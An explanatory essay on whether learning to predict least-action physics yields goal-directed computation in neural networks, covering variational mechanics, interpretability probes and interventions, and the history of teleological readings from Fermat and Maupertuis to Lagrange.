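# Does learning to predict systems that obey variational principles produce goal-directed internal computation?

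## The question and the mechanics behind it

Physicists can write the laws of motion as rules for the next instant, in which the forces on a body now determine its acceleration, and so where it will be a moment later. They can also write them as a variational principle, a law about whole paths. This principle assigns a number to each path a system might take between a given start and end. The system follows the path for which the number is stationary, meaning that small changes to the path leave the number unchanged to first order. In mechanics, this number is the action.

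For a ball thrown straight up, both forms of the law give the same flight. Someone who knows the height and speed at release can calculate the flight forward, instant by instant. If they know instead when and where the ball leaves the hand and when and where it comes back, they can consider every conceivable flight between those two events and pick the one with stationary action. The second description makes the ball seem to aim at the catch and find the best way there. The motion of pendulums and planets can be described the same way. The question is whether a neural network that learns to predict such motion comes to represent it as optimization toward an end, or even makes its predictions by pursuing an end itself. Hardly anyone has tested this directly, and much of the answer depends on what the mechanics does and does not imply.

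### The action of a thrown ball

Suppose the ball has a mass of one kilogram, gravity is 10 metres per second squared, and the ball returns to the hand after two seconds. Its heights are easy to compute step by step. The ball leaves at 10 metres per second and loses 5 metres per second every half second, so at half-second intervals its heights are 0, 3.75, 5, 3.75 and 0 metres.

The other method needs the Lagrangian, a function of positions and velocities from which one can derive the motion. In simple cases, this one included, it is kinetic energy minus potential energy. With m for mass, g for gravity, y for height and v for velocity:

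L = ½mv² − mgy

The action S is the Lagrangian added up over time, here from release at t = 0 to catch at t = 2:

S = ∫ L dt

The action is a functional, meaning that it takes an entire path as input and returns a number, whereas an ordinary function takes a number as input. *From Fermat's Principle to Physics Informed Neural Networks* (Razdan, Mazumdar et al., 2026) compares finding the action's stationary path to finding the point on a curve where the slope is zero.

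Flights of the form y = a(10t − 5t²) all leave the hand and return to it on time, and a sets how high they go. The velocity is 10a(1 − t), so the kinetic energy adds up to (100/3)a² over the flight. The potential energy adds up to (200/3)a. The action is therefore S(a) ≈ 33.3a² − 66.7a.

| a | Launch speed (m/s) | Peak height (m) | Kinetic energy, summed over time | Potential energy, summed over time | Action |
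|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 33.3 | 66.7 | −33.3 |
| 1.5 | 15 | 7.5 | 75 | 100 | −25 |

The action is lowest at a = 1, the real flight. Going higher adds potential energy, which lowers the action, but it also takes more speed, which raises it. The first effect grows in proportion to a and the second with its square, so above a = 1 the action increases again. Richard Feynman's 1964 *A special lecture* explains the true path as this same balance. Newton's law also rules out the other two candidates. At a = 0 the ball hovers for two seconds with nothing holding it up. At a = 1.5 its upward velocity would have to fall by 15 metres per second every second for it to return on time, but gravity reduces it by only 10.

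These candidate paths differ only in height. For this ball, the actual path has the lowest action. If another path departs from it by some amount η(t) that is zero at release and at catch, its action is higher by exactly ½∫(dη/dt)² dt, which is never negative. In other systems, the actual path can be a saddle point of the action rather than a minimum.

A computer can make the comparison without a formula for the answer. In *Finding Paths of Least Action with Gradient Descent*, Greydanus started with a path of random positions for a body under gravity, fixed the two ends, and had a program repeatedly shift the points in between to lower the action. The action fell from 5,425 to −2,500, and the path settled into the expected parabola. This method, whole-path optimization, adjusts a candidate motion according to its action. Step-by-step prediction, which computes each state from the one before,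 gives the same parabola, so you can't tell from the curve alone which method produced it.

### From the whole path to each moment

The methods agree because a condition on the whole path breaks up into a condition on every moment. Take the path y(t) that makes the action stationary and add a small disturbance εη(t), with η zero at both ends. To first order in ε the action changes by

δS = ε ∫ [ (∂L/∂y) η + (∂L/∂v) (dη/dt) ] dt

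Integration by parts moves the time derivative off η in the last term. It also produces a term at the two ends of the flight, which is zero because η is zero there. That leaves

δS = ε ∫ [ ∂L/∂y − d/dt(∂L/∂v) ] η dt

This has to vanish whatever η is. Feynman's proof takes an η that is zero except for a brief blip around one moment, so that the integral can vanish only if the bracket is zero at that moment. The blip could sit anywhere, so the bracket is zero throughout:

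d/dt(∂L/∂v) = ∂L/∂y

This is the Euler–Lagrange equation. For the ball, ∂L/∂v is mv and ∂L/∂y is −mg, so the equation becomes m dv/dt = −mg, which is Newton's law. The equation holds all along a path if and only if the action is stationary for that path, but it has no term for the catch or for alternative paths.

Another version of the same mechanics uses momentum instead of velocity. The momentum is p = ∂L/∂v, which is mv for the ball, and the Hamiltonian is H = pv − L, which is usually the total energy. For the ball, H = p²/2m + mgy. It stays at 50 joules for the whole flight, all kinetic at the hand and all potential at the top. Two equations, dy/dt = ∂H/∂p and dp/dt = −∂H/∂y, again determine the later motion from the present state. A network that tracks energy could therefore be using the Hamiltonian without comparing any paths.

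### Initial values and boundary values

An initial-value problem is to find the later motion from the present position and velocity, while a boundary-value problem is to find the motion between a given start and a given end. Wharton (2012), in *The Universe is not a Computer*, objects to treating the two as interchangeable, because their inputs and outputs differ. For the ball, the launch speed of 10 metres per second is an input to the initial-value problem and the catch at two seconds is an output, whereas the boundary-value problem takes the catch as an input and gives the launch speed. Both problems use the same Euler–Lagrange equation but supply it with different data.

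Fixing the two endpoints may also leave more than one possible path. In *Nature's Cost Function*, Strang, Caruso and Greydanus (2023) minimized the action for six systems, including a double pendulum and the planets of the inner solar system, and obtained paths nearly identical to those of a step-by-step solver. With a single pendulum, the search first settled on the solver's path. When it ran longer, it moved to another path that also obeys the laws of motion, in which the pendulum swings up, hangs vertically and then falls into the required final position. The two paths have different energies, which the endpoints do not fix. To stay near the path they wanted, Strang and colleagues started each search from the solver's own answer with noise added and stopped it early. The close match is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the searches had started without the solver's answer.

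Predicting a real ball's path is an initial-value problem. Rothkopf, Horowitz and Nordström (2026) remark in *From Exact Space-Time Symmetry Conservation to Automatic Mesh Refinement* that someone who already knew the final position would not need to solve for the trajectory. A network that has to predict the next position from past ones isn't given the final position either, so it can't aim for that position without predicting it first. This counts against the most direct argument from least action to goal-directed prediction.

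However, physicists have found a variational principle that needs only initial data. In *The classical mechanics of non-conservative systems*, Galley (2012) uses two copies of the path and subtracts the action of one from the action of the other. The copies must have equal positions and velocities at the final time, but those values are not fixed in advance. Rothkopf and colleagues applied a similar principle to a mass in constant gravity, the same physics as the thrown ball. They solved for all the time steps at once, with the initial position and velocity as the only physical data, and the error shrank roughly as the square of the step size. Whole-path computation therefore does not require knowing the ending in advance, and the form of a network's input cannot by itself rule it out.

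### Training a network and looking inside it

A neural network is a large formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. To train one to predict a sequence, such as a ball's height every tenth of a second, researchers feed it the heights so far, compare its output with the next height, and shift the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error. They repeat this many times. Networks can also be trained to predict quantities other than position. In *Lagrangian Neural Networks*, Cranmer, Greydanus and colleagues (2020) trained networks on the accelerations of a double pendulum from 600,000 random starting conditions.

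Training optimizes the network's weights. Once the weights are fixed, the network may or may not run an optimization of its own on each new input, and low prediction error doesn't show whether it does. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) gives the example of a lookup table that predicts every next position in tic-tac-toe perfectly but contains nothing worth calling a model of the game.

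Evidence has to come from the activations, the intermediate numbers that a network computes between input and output. A probe is a simple model, often a linear one, that researchers train to read a quantity off the activations. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress that a successful probe shows what one can decode from a network, not what the network uses. It may not even show that the network learned the quantity. Li and colleagues count a representation as learned only if an equally simple function could not have extracted it from the raw input. The ball's velocity fails this test for linear probes, since it is roughly the difference between two successive heights divided by the time step. Kinetic energy depends on the square of velocity, so finding it with a linear probe would be more informative.

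In an intervention, researchers change a network's activations and check whether the output changes as a hypothesis predicts. Suppose a probe has found a direction in the activations that seems to encode launch speed. Moving the activations along that direction, from the value for 10 metres per second to the value for 12, should change the predicted catch time from 2 seconds to 2.4. If the prediction does not change, the network was not using that direction for launch speed, however accurately the probe could read launch speed from it.

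A probe can decode a variable well without finding the direction that the model uses. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, probed the language model Llama-2-7B for the birth years of named people. They then replaced the component of one person's activations along the probe's direction with another person's, and checked whether the model's predicted decade changed to match. An ordinary least-squares probe decoded birth years best, but swapping along its direction left an error of 13.7, the same as with no intervention. A probe with a penalty on large weights decoded birth years less accurately, but swapping along its direction cut the error to 7.1. The ordinary probe puts most of its weight on directions in which the activations barely vary, and these directions correlate with birth year but don't drive the output.

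Some of its lead in decoding may be due to overfitting, since Emneby and colleagues fitted and scored it on the same 8,000 prompts. But they found the same split in a small transformer (the type of network behind most language models) using every possible input sequence up to eight symbols long, which eliminates sampling noise. Interventions have limits too because, according to Barez and colleagues, a change to the activations can produce the expected behaviour through an unintended pathway. A successful intervention is therefore evidence of causal influence but does not yet explain the mechanism.

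### Four claims

To say that learning least-action physics produces goal-directed computation is to run together several claims, which need different evidence:

1. The physical system has ends. The ball moves as it does for the sake of some outcome.
2. The model represents the system as optimizing. Its activations encode the motion as the best or stationary one among alternatives, and its predictions depend on that encoding.
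3. The model's own computation optimizes. As it runs, it improves candidate answers according to some objective.
4. That optimization pursues an end. A represented outcome guides the selection of outputs that bring it about.

Whether the ball has goals is an old question about physics. *The theory of the double preparation* (2013) quotes Henri Poincaré's complaint that the principle of least action presents the moving body as "a living and free entity". No experiment on a network can answer this question, and the answer wouldn't determine what a network represents. A network can model the ball's motion incorrectly, or model it correctly without representing goals, since the Euler–Lagrange equation describes the same motion without mentioning them.

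A model can also represent optimization without performing it. A language model that has learned mechanics from a textbook may well represent the ball as minimizing its action without minimizing anything itself when it answers. To show that a motion predictor represents the ball this way, researchers would have to find something like the action of alternative flight paths in its activations, then show by intervention that its predictions depend on it. Finding position, velocity and energy would not be enough, because step-by-step prediction also uses them.

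Greydanus's program is the reverse case. It plainly optimizes, but it doesn't describe the ball as an agent. Its only description of the ball is a formula for two energies. It is also a poor example of pursuing a goal, because its path finishes at the right place only because Greydanus fixed the last point. The program selects for low action, and nothing in it works to bring about the catch. Whether low action could itself count as its goal depends on what one requires of a goal. A trained network that contained such a search would be an internal optimizer, but there would be the same doubt about whether it had a goal.

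## Stationary action compared with minimizing a cost

An agent that minimizes a cost, such as a driver who wants the quickest way home, takes the option with the lowest cost and would switch if a neighbouring option had a lower one. The thrown ball fits this description because every other flight between the same release and catch has a higher action. Most systems fit it less well, and how closely each one resembles a cost-minimizing agent depends on how it departs from the description.

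### When the action is not least

Take a weight on a spring, without friction, at a displacement x from its resting point. Its Lagrangian is

L = ½mv² − ½mω²x²

where ω sets the pace of the swing, so that one full cycle takes 2π/ω. Suppose x(t) is a true path lasting from 0 to T, and add a disturbance η(t) that is zero at both ends. The first-order change in the action vanishes because the path is stationary. What remains is the second variation:

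ΔS = ½m ∫ [(dη/dt)² − ω²η²] dt

For the spring, the disturbance adds kinetic energy, which raises the action, and, because the spring's potential energy curves upward, it also adds potential energy, which lowers the action. The ball's formula had only the kinetic part, because its potential energy is a straight-line function of height.

Let the disturbance be a single slow arch, η = ε sin(πt/T). The squares of sine and cosine both average ½ over the path, so

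ΔS = (mε²T/4)(π²/T² − ω²)

With m = ω = 1, the change in action is about +0.73ε² for a path lasting two seconds and −0.38ε² for one lasting four. For a disturbance that goes first to one side and then to the other, ε sin(2πt/T), the π² in the formula becomes 4π², and the four-second action rises by about 1.47ε². The four-second path is therefore a saddle point, because some nearby paths have lower action and others have higher action. The table gives the change in action, in units of ε², for disturbances with one, two and three arches.

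| Duration of path (s) | One arch | Two arches | Three arches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.73 | +4.43 | +10.60 |
| π | 0 | +2.36 | +6.28 |
| 4 | −0.38 | +1.47 | +4.55 |
| 7 | −1.40 | −0.34 | +1.42 |

These formulas are exact for a disturbance of any size because the Lagrangian has no terms above second order. A weight that stays at rest for four seconds has zero action. Pulling it out by ε and letting it back in along the arch gives an action of −0.38ε², so a larger excursion always has a lower action, and no path has the lowest. An agent that minimized the action would pull the weight out as far as the spring allowed. A program that kept lowering the action, as Greydanus's does for the falling body, would never settle here. The pendulum search by Strang and colleagues came close to the solver's path and later left it, as one would expect near a saddle.

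Gray and Taylor (2007) explain in *When action is not least* how long a path can get before its action stops being minimal. Suppose two identical particles leave the same place at the same moment with slightly different velocities. If they meet again, the meeting point in the limit of equal velocities is called the kinetic focus, or conjugate point. A path that ends before its kinetic focus has minimal action, and a path that continues beyond it is a saddle point of the action. On the spring, the faster weight travels further out, where the pull is stronger, and both weights return to the starting point after half a cycle, here π seconds, so that is when they reach the kinetic focus. Two balls thrown upward at 10 and 11 metres per second move apart by a metre every second and never meet in flight. A thrown ball's path therefore has no kinetic focus, and its action is always least.

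The focus can come before or after half a cycle, depending on how the potential energy grows with distance from the centre. For a particle launched from the centre, Gray and Taylor put it at about 0.65 of a half-cycle when the potential energy grows as x⁴, and at four-thirds of a half-cycle when it grows in proportion to distance. A path can also pass more than one focus. The seven-second path in the table passes a second one at 2π seconds, so two independent disturbances lower its action.

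At the focus itself, requiring the action to be stationary does not determine a single path. A weight that leaves the centre returns there after π seconds whatever its launch speed, and all of these swings have the same action. If the weight has to be anywhere else at that moment, no launch speed works. Horowitz and Rothkopf (2026) note in *Hamilton Revised* that boundary-value problems in general can have one solution, several or none.

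Physicists have often been careless about whether the action is a minimum, a maximum or a saddle. Lagrange wrote that it could be a maximum, and Gray and Taylor admit to having made the same mistake. *Is There a Basis for Teleology in Physics?* (Helrich, 2007) describes the action of the actual motion as either a maximum or a minimum, which leaves out saddles. When the Lagrangian is kinetic minus potential energy, a maximum is impossible, because adding tiny, rapid wiggles to the path can always raise the action. The wiggles increase the kinetic energy a lot and barely change the potential energy.

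The comparison with minimization holds over short stretches. A curve is a true path exactly when every sufficiently short piece of it has minimal action, so the weight on the spring does minimize its action over, say, any quarter of a second. But this gives no reason to call the motion far-sighted, because the path as a whole may not have minimal action. Similarly, a traveller who flies the long way round the globe along a great circle takes the shortest route between any two nearby points on the way, but not the shortest route to the destination.

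### One motion, many Lagrangians

For the thrown ball, one can add to the Lagrangian the time derivative of mgty, which is mgy + mgtv. The potential energy cancels:

L′ = ½mv² − mgy + (mgy + mgtv) = ½mv² + mgtv

Over a whole flight, the added part contributes mgty at the catch minus mgty at release. Both are zero, so every candidate flight has the same action as before. The Euler–Lagrange equation is now d/dt(mv + mgt) = 0, which again gives an acceleration of −g. But L′ does not contain the height, so the balance between kinetic and potential energy that seemed to explain the ball's path belongs to one way of writing the Lagrangian.

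Non-uniqueness alone doesn't distinguish the action from a cost, because costs and utility functions aren't unique either. If every route home crosses the same toll bridge, adding the toll to the cost of each route doesn't change which route is cheapest. Similarly, a utility function assigns higher numbers to outcomes that an agent prefers, and adding a constant to it or multiplying it by a positive number leaves the agent's choices unchanged.

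A preference has to distinguish better from worse, but the condition that action be stationary does not. *Machine learning of continuous and discrete variational ODEs* (2024) counts two Lagrangians as equivalent if one is the other multiplied by any non-zero number, even a negative one, plus a constant and a total time derivative. If the sign of a ball's Lagrangian is reversed, the ball follows the path of greatest action instead of least, and it flies exactly as before. Utilities can be multiplied only by a positive number, because a driver whose utilities had their signs reversed would take the worst road home.

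Some systems allow even more freedom in the choice of Lagrangian. *Not so Classical Mechanics* defines inequivalent Lagrangians as those that give the same equations of motion but differ by more than a total derivative. The simplest case is a body with no forces on it. Its usual Lagrangian, for unit mass, is ½v², but v⁴ also works, because the Euler–Lagrange equation then keeps 4v³ constant, and therefore v.

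| Candidate motion | Action with ½v² | Action with v⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s throughout (the true motion) | 2 | 4 |
| 2 m/s for two seconds, then at rest | 4 | 32 |
| 2.5 m/s for one second, then 0.5 m/s | 3.5 | 39.3 |

Both Lagrangians select the steady glide, but they rank the other two motions in opposite orders. For a driver choosing between roads, that would be a real difference in preferences, and closing the best road would show which one the driver preferred next. Watching the free body shows only the steady glide, which doesn't distinguish between the two rankings.

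Physicists can narrow the choice of Lagrangian by requiring more than the correct motion. *Variational Inverse Problems for Second Order ODEs with and without Constraints* (Prince, Mestdag and Martín de Diego, 2026) considers free-particle Lagrangians made of the ordinary kinetic energy, a potential and a term linear in velocity. Within that family, the Lagrangian is unique up to a total derivative. Quantum theory also constrains the choice, because actions with the same classical equations can lead to different quantum theories. But as *Canonical quantization of so-called non-Lagrangian systems* points out, the equations of motion contain no information about which quantum theory is right. Records of classical trajectories don't contain it either, which limits what one could look for in a network trained only on such records.

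### Friction and the Helmholtz conditions

Every case discussed so far has had a Lagrangian. The inverse problem of the calculus of variations is to determine whether a given equation of motion has one. *New progress in the inverse problem in the calculus of variations* (2014) traces the problem to Hermann von Helmholtz in 1887 and credits Sonin with solving it for single equations in 1886.

Helmholtz's test uses the fact that differentiating an ordinary function with respect to two variables gives the same result in either order. The Euler–Lagrange equations are the derivative of the action, so they must show the same symmetry. A small change to one coordinate at one time must affect the equation for another coordinate at another time exactly as much as the reverse. Mathematicians call such equations self-adjoint. In *Generalized Lagrangian Neural Networks*, Xiao, Zhang and Tang (2024) quote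 the theorem that a system has a Lagrangian as it stands if and only if it is self-adjoint.

Friction breaks the symmetry. A spring with damping obeys

dv/dt + αv + λx = 0

where α is the strength of the damping and λ that of the spring. Exchanging the two changes in Helmholtz's test reverses the sign of the middle term and leaves the others alone. The result is the equation of an oscillator that gains energy as it moves. Since the two equations differ, the damped oscillator has no Lagrangian as it stands.

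One may, however, multiply the equation by something first. This does not alter the motion, but it can restore the symmetry. *The inverse problem of the calculus of variations for discrete systems* (2017) gives an example of a system that fails the original test and passes once one allows multipliers. With several coordinates, the multiplier is a matrix g, which must be symmetric and invertible. The Helmholtz conditions on g, which *A generalization of Szebehely's inverse problem of dynamics* (2013) writes out in full, amount to this:

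- Along every motion, g changes at a rate that depends on how the forces vary with velocity.
- The dependence of g on the velocities is symmetric, so that g can be the second derivative of a single Lagrangian with respect to them.
- After weighting by g, moving one coordinate affects the force on another as much as the other way round, with a correction if the forces depend on velocity.

For a single coordinate, only the condition on the rate of change has any force. In the damped oscillator, it becomes dg/dt = αg, which g = e^(αt) satisfies. The corresponding Lagrangian is

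L = e^(αt)(½v² − ½λx²)

and its Euler–Lagrange equation is the damped equation multiplied by e^(αt).

An agent with this Lagrangian as its cost would be strange, because it would care more and more about later moments. If α is 0.1 per second, each moment would count about 2.7 times as much as the moment ten seconds earlier. The motion doesn't require this weighting. *On the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian description of the damped linear harmonic oscillator*, by Chandrasekar, Senthilvelan and Lakshmanan, gives Lagrangians for the same oscillator that do not depend on time, because g can vary with position and velocity instead. For a body slowed by drag alone, with no spring, the paper's Lagrangian is v ln v − v − αx, which gives d(ln v)/dt = −α, the ordinary law of drag. The associated Hamiltonian, v + αx, stays constant while the body loses energy, so a conserved quantity found in a damped system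 need not be its energy.

With more coordinates, a multiplier may not exist. *Isotropic submanifolds and the inverse problem for mechanical constrained systems* (2014) reports that a single equation always has a Lagrangian, that Jesse Douglas classified pairs of equations in 1941, and that no complete classification exists for larger systems. A pair without one is

d²x/dt² = x² + y²,  d²y/dt² = x

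These forces do not depend on velocity, so the entries of g must stay constant along each motion. The symmetry condition requires 2y·g₁₁ = 2x·g₁₂ + g₂₂. With constant entries, this is the equation of a straight line in x and y, but a typical motion of this system curves, so all three entries must be zero and g is not invertible. Separately, Prince and colleagues note that classical variational principles do not describe motion under constraints such as rolling without slipping, though one can still use a Lagrangian to derive the equations another way.

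Even these failures depend on the choice of variables. *On the action principle for a system of differential equations* (2007) shows that any set of first-order equations has a suitable multiplier. Treating velocity as a separate variable turns each second-order equation into two first-order ones, and the pair above then has an action. *Canonical quantization of so-called non-Lagrangian systems* describes a cruder method, which is to multiply each equation by a new auxiliary variable and use the sum as a Lagrangian. Varying the auxiliary variables returns the original equations, whatever they were. If having an action were a sign of purpose, a system could gain or lose its purpose when its equations were rewritten.

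### An action that needs only initial data

Galley's action principle uses two copies of the path to deal with both friction and the fixed endpoint. Galley argues that the two problems are connected, using a pair of coupled oscillators. Suppose one solves for the second oscillator, substitutes the solution into the action, and applies the ordinary principle to the first oscillator alone. The force on the first oscillator at each moment then depends on its future positions as well as its past ones, and the equation cannot describe a loss of energy. The future positions enter the equation because the end of the path is fixed. With two copies and an open end, the force depends only on the past.

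The doubled action is

S = ∫ [L(x₁, v₁) − L(x₂, v₂) + K] dt

where K is a function of both copies that represents forces such as friction. After varying the paths, one sets the two copies equal. For a body with drag, write x₋ for the gap x₁ − x₂ and v₊ for the average velocity. Galley takes L to be the plain kinetic energy and K to be −αx₋v₊. Varying the gap then yields m dv/dt = −αv, the law of drag, with no growing exponential. The energy falls at the rate αv², as it should.

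The reason this works is less mysterious than the doubling suggests. Integrating the drag action by parts gives

S = −∫ x₋ [m dv₊/dt + αv₊] dt

This is the equation of motion multiplied by an auxiliary variable, as in the crude method above. A different K would produce a different force, so the existence of such an action restricts the law very little. The second copy is also not a path the body might have taken instead. *Introducing SINFONIA* (2026), which applies the method to orbits, treats the two histories as auxiliary variables, not as two physical systems.

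The doubled action also would not work as a cost to minimize. *Hamiltonian treatment of non-conservative systems* (2025) notes that it must change sign when the two copies are swapped, because both represent the same physical path. The action is therefore zero at the physical solution, where the copies coincide. Swapping any nearby pair of paths with positive action gives a pair with negative action, so the physical solution can never be a minimum, even for a short path.

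The principle still requires the gap between the copies to be zero at the final time, and the equation for the gap is solved backward from there. But the solution is a gap of zero throughout, so this condition has no effect on the motion. Researchers are still revising the exact form of the principle. In a numerical implementation of Galley's version, the computed path jumped unphysically at the last time step. Horowitz and Rothkopf derive the principle from quantum mechanics and conclude that the action needs an extra term, the initial momentum times the initial gap. They show this for systems without friction and expect it to hold for systems with friction, but have not checked.

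It is easy enough to construct a quantity that does behave like a cost. For the body with drag, take all paths with the right initial position and velocity, and assign to each one

R = ∫ (m dv/dt + αv)² dt

R is zero for the real motion and positive for every other path. It requires no information about the ending, it works with friction, and the real motion is always a minimum of R, never a saddle. But constructing R only requires squaring the equation of motion, and the same method works for any such equation, including the pair that had no Lagrangian. Every motion that obeys a law of this kind therefore minimizes some cost, so minimizing a cost is no reason to single out any of them as goal-directed.

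## Whether least-action principles imply purposes in nature

Another argument for purpose in physics does not depend on treating the action as a cost. It starts from the way the principle explains things. Someone who asks why the ball was 5 metres up after one second can get the answer that only that flight makes the action stationary between the release and the catch. At one second, the catch had not happened yet. In steps, the argument is:

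1. Action principles explain motion.
2. They explain it by referring to the whole path, including its end.
3. An explanation that refers to a later state is teleological.
4. Therefore, some explanations in physics are teleological.

Those who regard the principle as a by-product of the equations of motion will deny that it explains anything. Galley's version takes only initial data, so one can use an action principle without knowing the final state. A later state can also appear in an explanation without being a goal, which makes premise 3 the hardest to defend.

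### Fermat, Leibniz and the path of light

The argument is older than the action. In 1662 Pierre de Fermat derived the bending of light in water from the assumption that light takes the quickest route between two points. Suppose light travels at speed v₁ in air and v₂ in water, and that the ray makes an angle α with the perpendicular above the surface and β below it. Sliding the crossing point a small distance d along the surface, away from the lamp, makes the route through the air longer by d sin α and the route through the water shorter by d sin β. The travel time is stationary when the two effects cancel:

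sin α / v₁ = sin β / v₂

René Descartes had already published a law of the same form in 1637, deriving it by comparing light to tennis balls hit through thin cloth. Fermat set out to refute Descartes and was astonished to arrive at the same result, as McDonough (2009) recounts in *Leibniz on Natural Teleology and the Laws of Optics*.

Descartes's followers believed that light travels faster in water than in air, in which case the bent ray does not take the quickest route. They also pointed out that light reflected from a curved mirror can take a longer route than nearby alternatives. Suppose a lamp and a target are inside a circular mirror with a radius of 1 metre, 0.8 metres to the left and right of the centre. A ray that bounces off the top of the circle travels 2.56 metres, but bouncing half a metre to the side would shorten the route to 2.48 metres. If the mirror were instead flat and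 touched the circle at the top, the ray would follow the same route, but bouncing half a metre to the side would lengthen it to 2.68 metres. Fermat proposed treating any curved mirror as the flat one that touches it at the point of reflection, which his opponents regarded as a makeshift fix for a defective principle.

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz made the patch unnecessary by dropping the requirement of a minimum. He held that the ray takes the "most determined" path, the one that is unique with respect to "ease", meaning distance multiplied by the resistance of the medium. Near a highest or lowest value, paths of equal ease come in pairs, one on either side, and only the path at the turning point is unpaired. In modern terms, Leibniz required ease to be stationary, meaning that its derivative is zero, so both mirrors obey the same rule.

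A remaining objection was that a ray of light has no mind, so it can't work out where it is going or how best to get there. Leibniz replied that it doesn't need a mind because a law determines its path, just as the laws of collision determine the paths of bodies that have no knowledge of those laws. He also held that every physical event has both a complete mechanical explanation and a teleological one. McDonough calls this a thin conception of teleology. It requires that the explanation appeal to an outcome, and that in different circumstances the behaviour would have changed as needed to bring that outcome about. The ray doesn't have to intend the outcome or benefit from it.

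The philosopher Ernest Nagel thought this conception too thin. A ball displaced from the bottom of a bowl rolls back, but the restoring force is a consequence of the displacement. In a kidney, by contrast, the amount of water in the blood and the organ's activity could vary independently if the body were not organized to keep the blood's composition steady. Nagel counted only the second kind of system as goal-directed, because otherwise nearly every process would qualify and the term would be useless for telling systems apart. McDonough answers that Leibniz did not want to separate teleological systems from others and was glad to find both kinds of explanation everywhere. This works as a defence of Leibniz, but it makes the conclusion much less interesting, because calling the ball's flight teleological then means little more than that it obeys a variational principle.

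The requirement that behaviour adjust to circumstances is more demanding, and light arguably fails it. McDonough uses it to explain why nobody sees a purpose in a billiard ball, even when one can work out its earlier velocity from its later one, because the ball would not have changed course in order to arrive where it did. A ray of light would not either. When a laser beam reflects off a mirror onto a target, tilting the mirror by 5 degrees turns the beam by 10 degrees, and it misses. A bear that wants honey, McDonough's example of ordinary teleology, would walk around a barrier to get it. With a lamp that shines in all directions, some light may still reach the target after the tilt, but by a different ray. All that stays true of the laser beam is that its route is stationary between the laser and wherever the beam lands. If the beam has an end, that end is for its route to be stationary,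 and it has nothing to do with the target.

### Maupertuis's thrifty nature

In 1744 Pierre Louis Maupertuis proposed a much thicker kind of purpose. Nature, he claimed, carries out every change as economically as possible, and what it economizes is mass times speed times distance, added up along the path:

A = ∫ mv ds

Maupertuis called this quantity the action and described it as "the true expense of Nature". His action, A, differs from the modern action, S, used so far. For a body with fixed energy E, A equals S plus E times the duration of the motion.

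Maupertuis, like Newton, thought that light speeds up in water. Making speed times distance stationary gives v₁ sin α = v₂ sin β, which is Fermat's law with the speeds swapped. For light entering water, sin α is about 4/3 of sin β, so Fermat's principle requires light to travel at about three quarters of its air speed in water, and Maupertuis's requires about four thirds. Both principles predict the observed bending, so measuring it could not show whether light minimizes time or action. Nineteenth-century experiments found that light is slower in water, as Fermat's principle requires.

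By then physicists had long abandoned the idea that nature is economical with action. *Mathematizing Metaphysics* (Veldman, 2023) argues that the idea failed because nobody could give it a consistent mathematical form, rather than because philosophers had discredited final causes, which is the usual explanation. The idea required action to be a quantity that can be used up, nature to use as little of it as possible, and this rule to hold for all physical processes.

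Leonhard Euler, Maupertuis's ally, observed that reversing the sign of the action or adding a constant to it makes no difference. The action therefore lacks the fixed zero and the distinction between spending and receiving that a budget needs. Since distance is speed times time, the action A is also the integral of mv² over time. Leibniz had called mv² "living force" and held that it was conserved, so the critic Patrick d'Arcy could ask whether nature was minimizing something or conserving it.

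The curved mirror was again a counterexample to minimization, as were cases such as a weighted bar in unstable equilibrium, where the relevant quantity is at a maximum. Historians often treat these counterexamples as decisive, but Veldman does not, because a determined metaphysician could have made the weaker claim that nature prefers minima and reaches them when circumstances allow.

That retreat became untenable once the principle also had to be universal. Bodies at rest have no path and therefore zero action, so the principle doesn't determine how a lever balances. Nor does the action of a path determine the velocities of bodies after a collision. Maupertuis wrote a separate rule for each case, with a different quantity to minimize. Euler then tried to prove that the rules for rest and motion were equivalent. One step of the proof assumed that nature intends to be sparing. The proof ended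 with the wrong sign, so that it minimized a constant minus the action instead of the action itself. Euler excused this by writing that the difference between a maximum and a minimum was "of no consequence in Nature itself", which contradicts the assumption his proof relied on.

Veldman makes a strong case that these difficulties were good reasons to give up the idea, but it is less certain that they were why people gave it up. Veldman relies on Euler's silence, since Euler stopped defending thrifty nature after 1753 but never repudiated it in print. Euler had other motives for silence, because Samuel König had accused Maupertuis of plagiarism and Voltaire had made Maupertuis a laughingstock. The published objections are better evidence that the difficulties mattered. Jean le Rond d'Alembert disliked teleology and could have dismissed the idea on general grounds, but he instead criticized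 the arbitrary formula for the action, the curved mirror and the shifting versions of the rule. None of this counts against Leibniz's principle for light, which never required a budget or a minimum.

### Planck, Hilbert and the logical empiricists

When physicists returned to least action around 1900, they were impressed by how many theories they could write in the same form. Mechanics, electrodynamics, thermodynamics and relativity all had action principles. Max Planck ranked the principle above other physical laws because it had survived Einstein's relativity, in which observers who move differently disagree about lengths and times but agree about the action. He also distinguished the general scheme from any particular Lagrangian. David Hilbert made the principle central to his efforts to derive physical theories from axioms. He largely used it to reach the equations of general relativity,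 although Einstein reached the same equations by a different route, as Smart and Thébault point out in *Dispositions and the Principle of Least Action Revisited*.

On this formal reading, the principle specifies the form a physical law should have and leaves open whether nature economizes on anything. According to Terekhovich (2015), in *Metaphysics of the Principle of Least Action*, Planck considered talk of final causes an alternative and equally valid way of describing ordinary causation. Ernst Mach, by contrast, attributed the economy to the physicist, who prefers the shortest description that fits the phenomena.

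The logical empiricists wrote almost nothing about the principle of least action, though they wanted to rid science of metaphysics and so had reason to attack or reinterpret it. Moritz Schlick had studied under Planck, and Hans Hahn and Philipp Frank had close ties to Hilbert's university, Göttingen. The philosopher Michael Stöltzner argues that worries about teleology were not the main reason for their silence. He thinks they mistook Hilbert's axiomatic method for a version of Planck's realism, which they considered metaphysical, and separated mathematics from physics so strictly that they had no place for a principle that mattered because of its mathematical form. If he is right, their silence should not be read as a judgment on whether the principle implies purposes.

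### The principle as a by-product of local laws

The simplest way to avoid purposes is to treat the principle of least action as a consequence of the ordinary laws of mechanics, as Joseph-Louis Lagrange did. Glick (2023), in *The principle of least action and teleological explanation in physics*, traces this attitude from Lagrange to the physicists Wolfgang Yourgrau and Stanley Mandelstam. Their 1968 textbook held that the choice between the moment-by-moment and whole-path forms of a law is only a matter of convenience, and that metaphysical speculation about the action is unintelligible.

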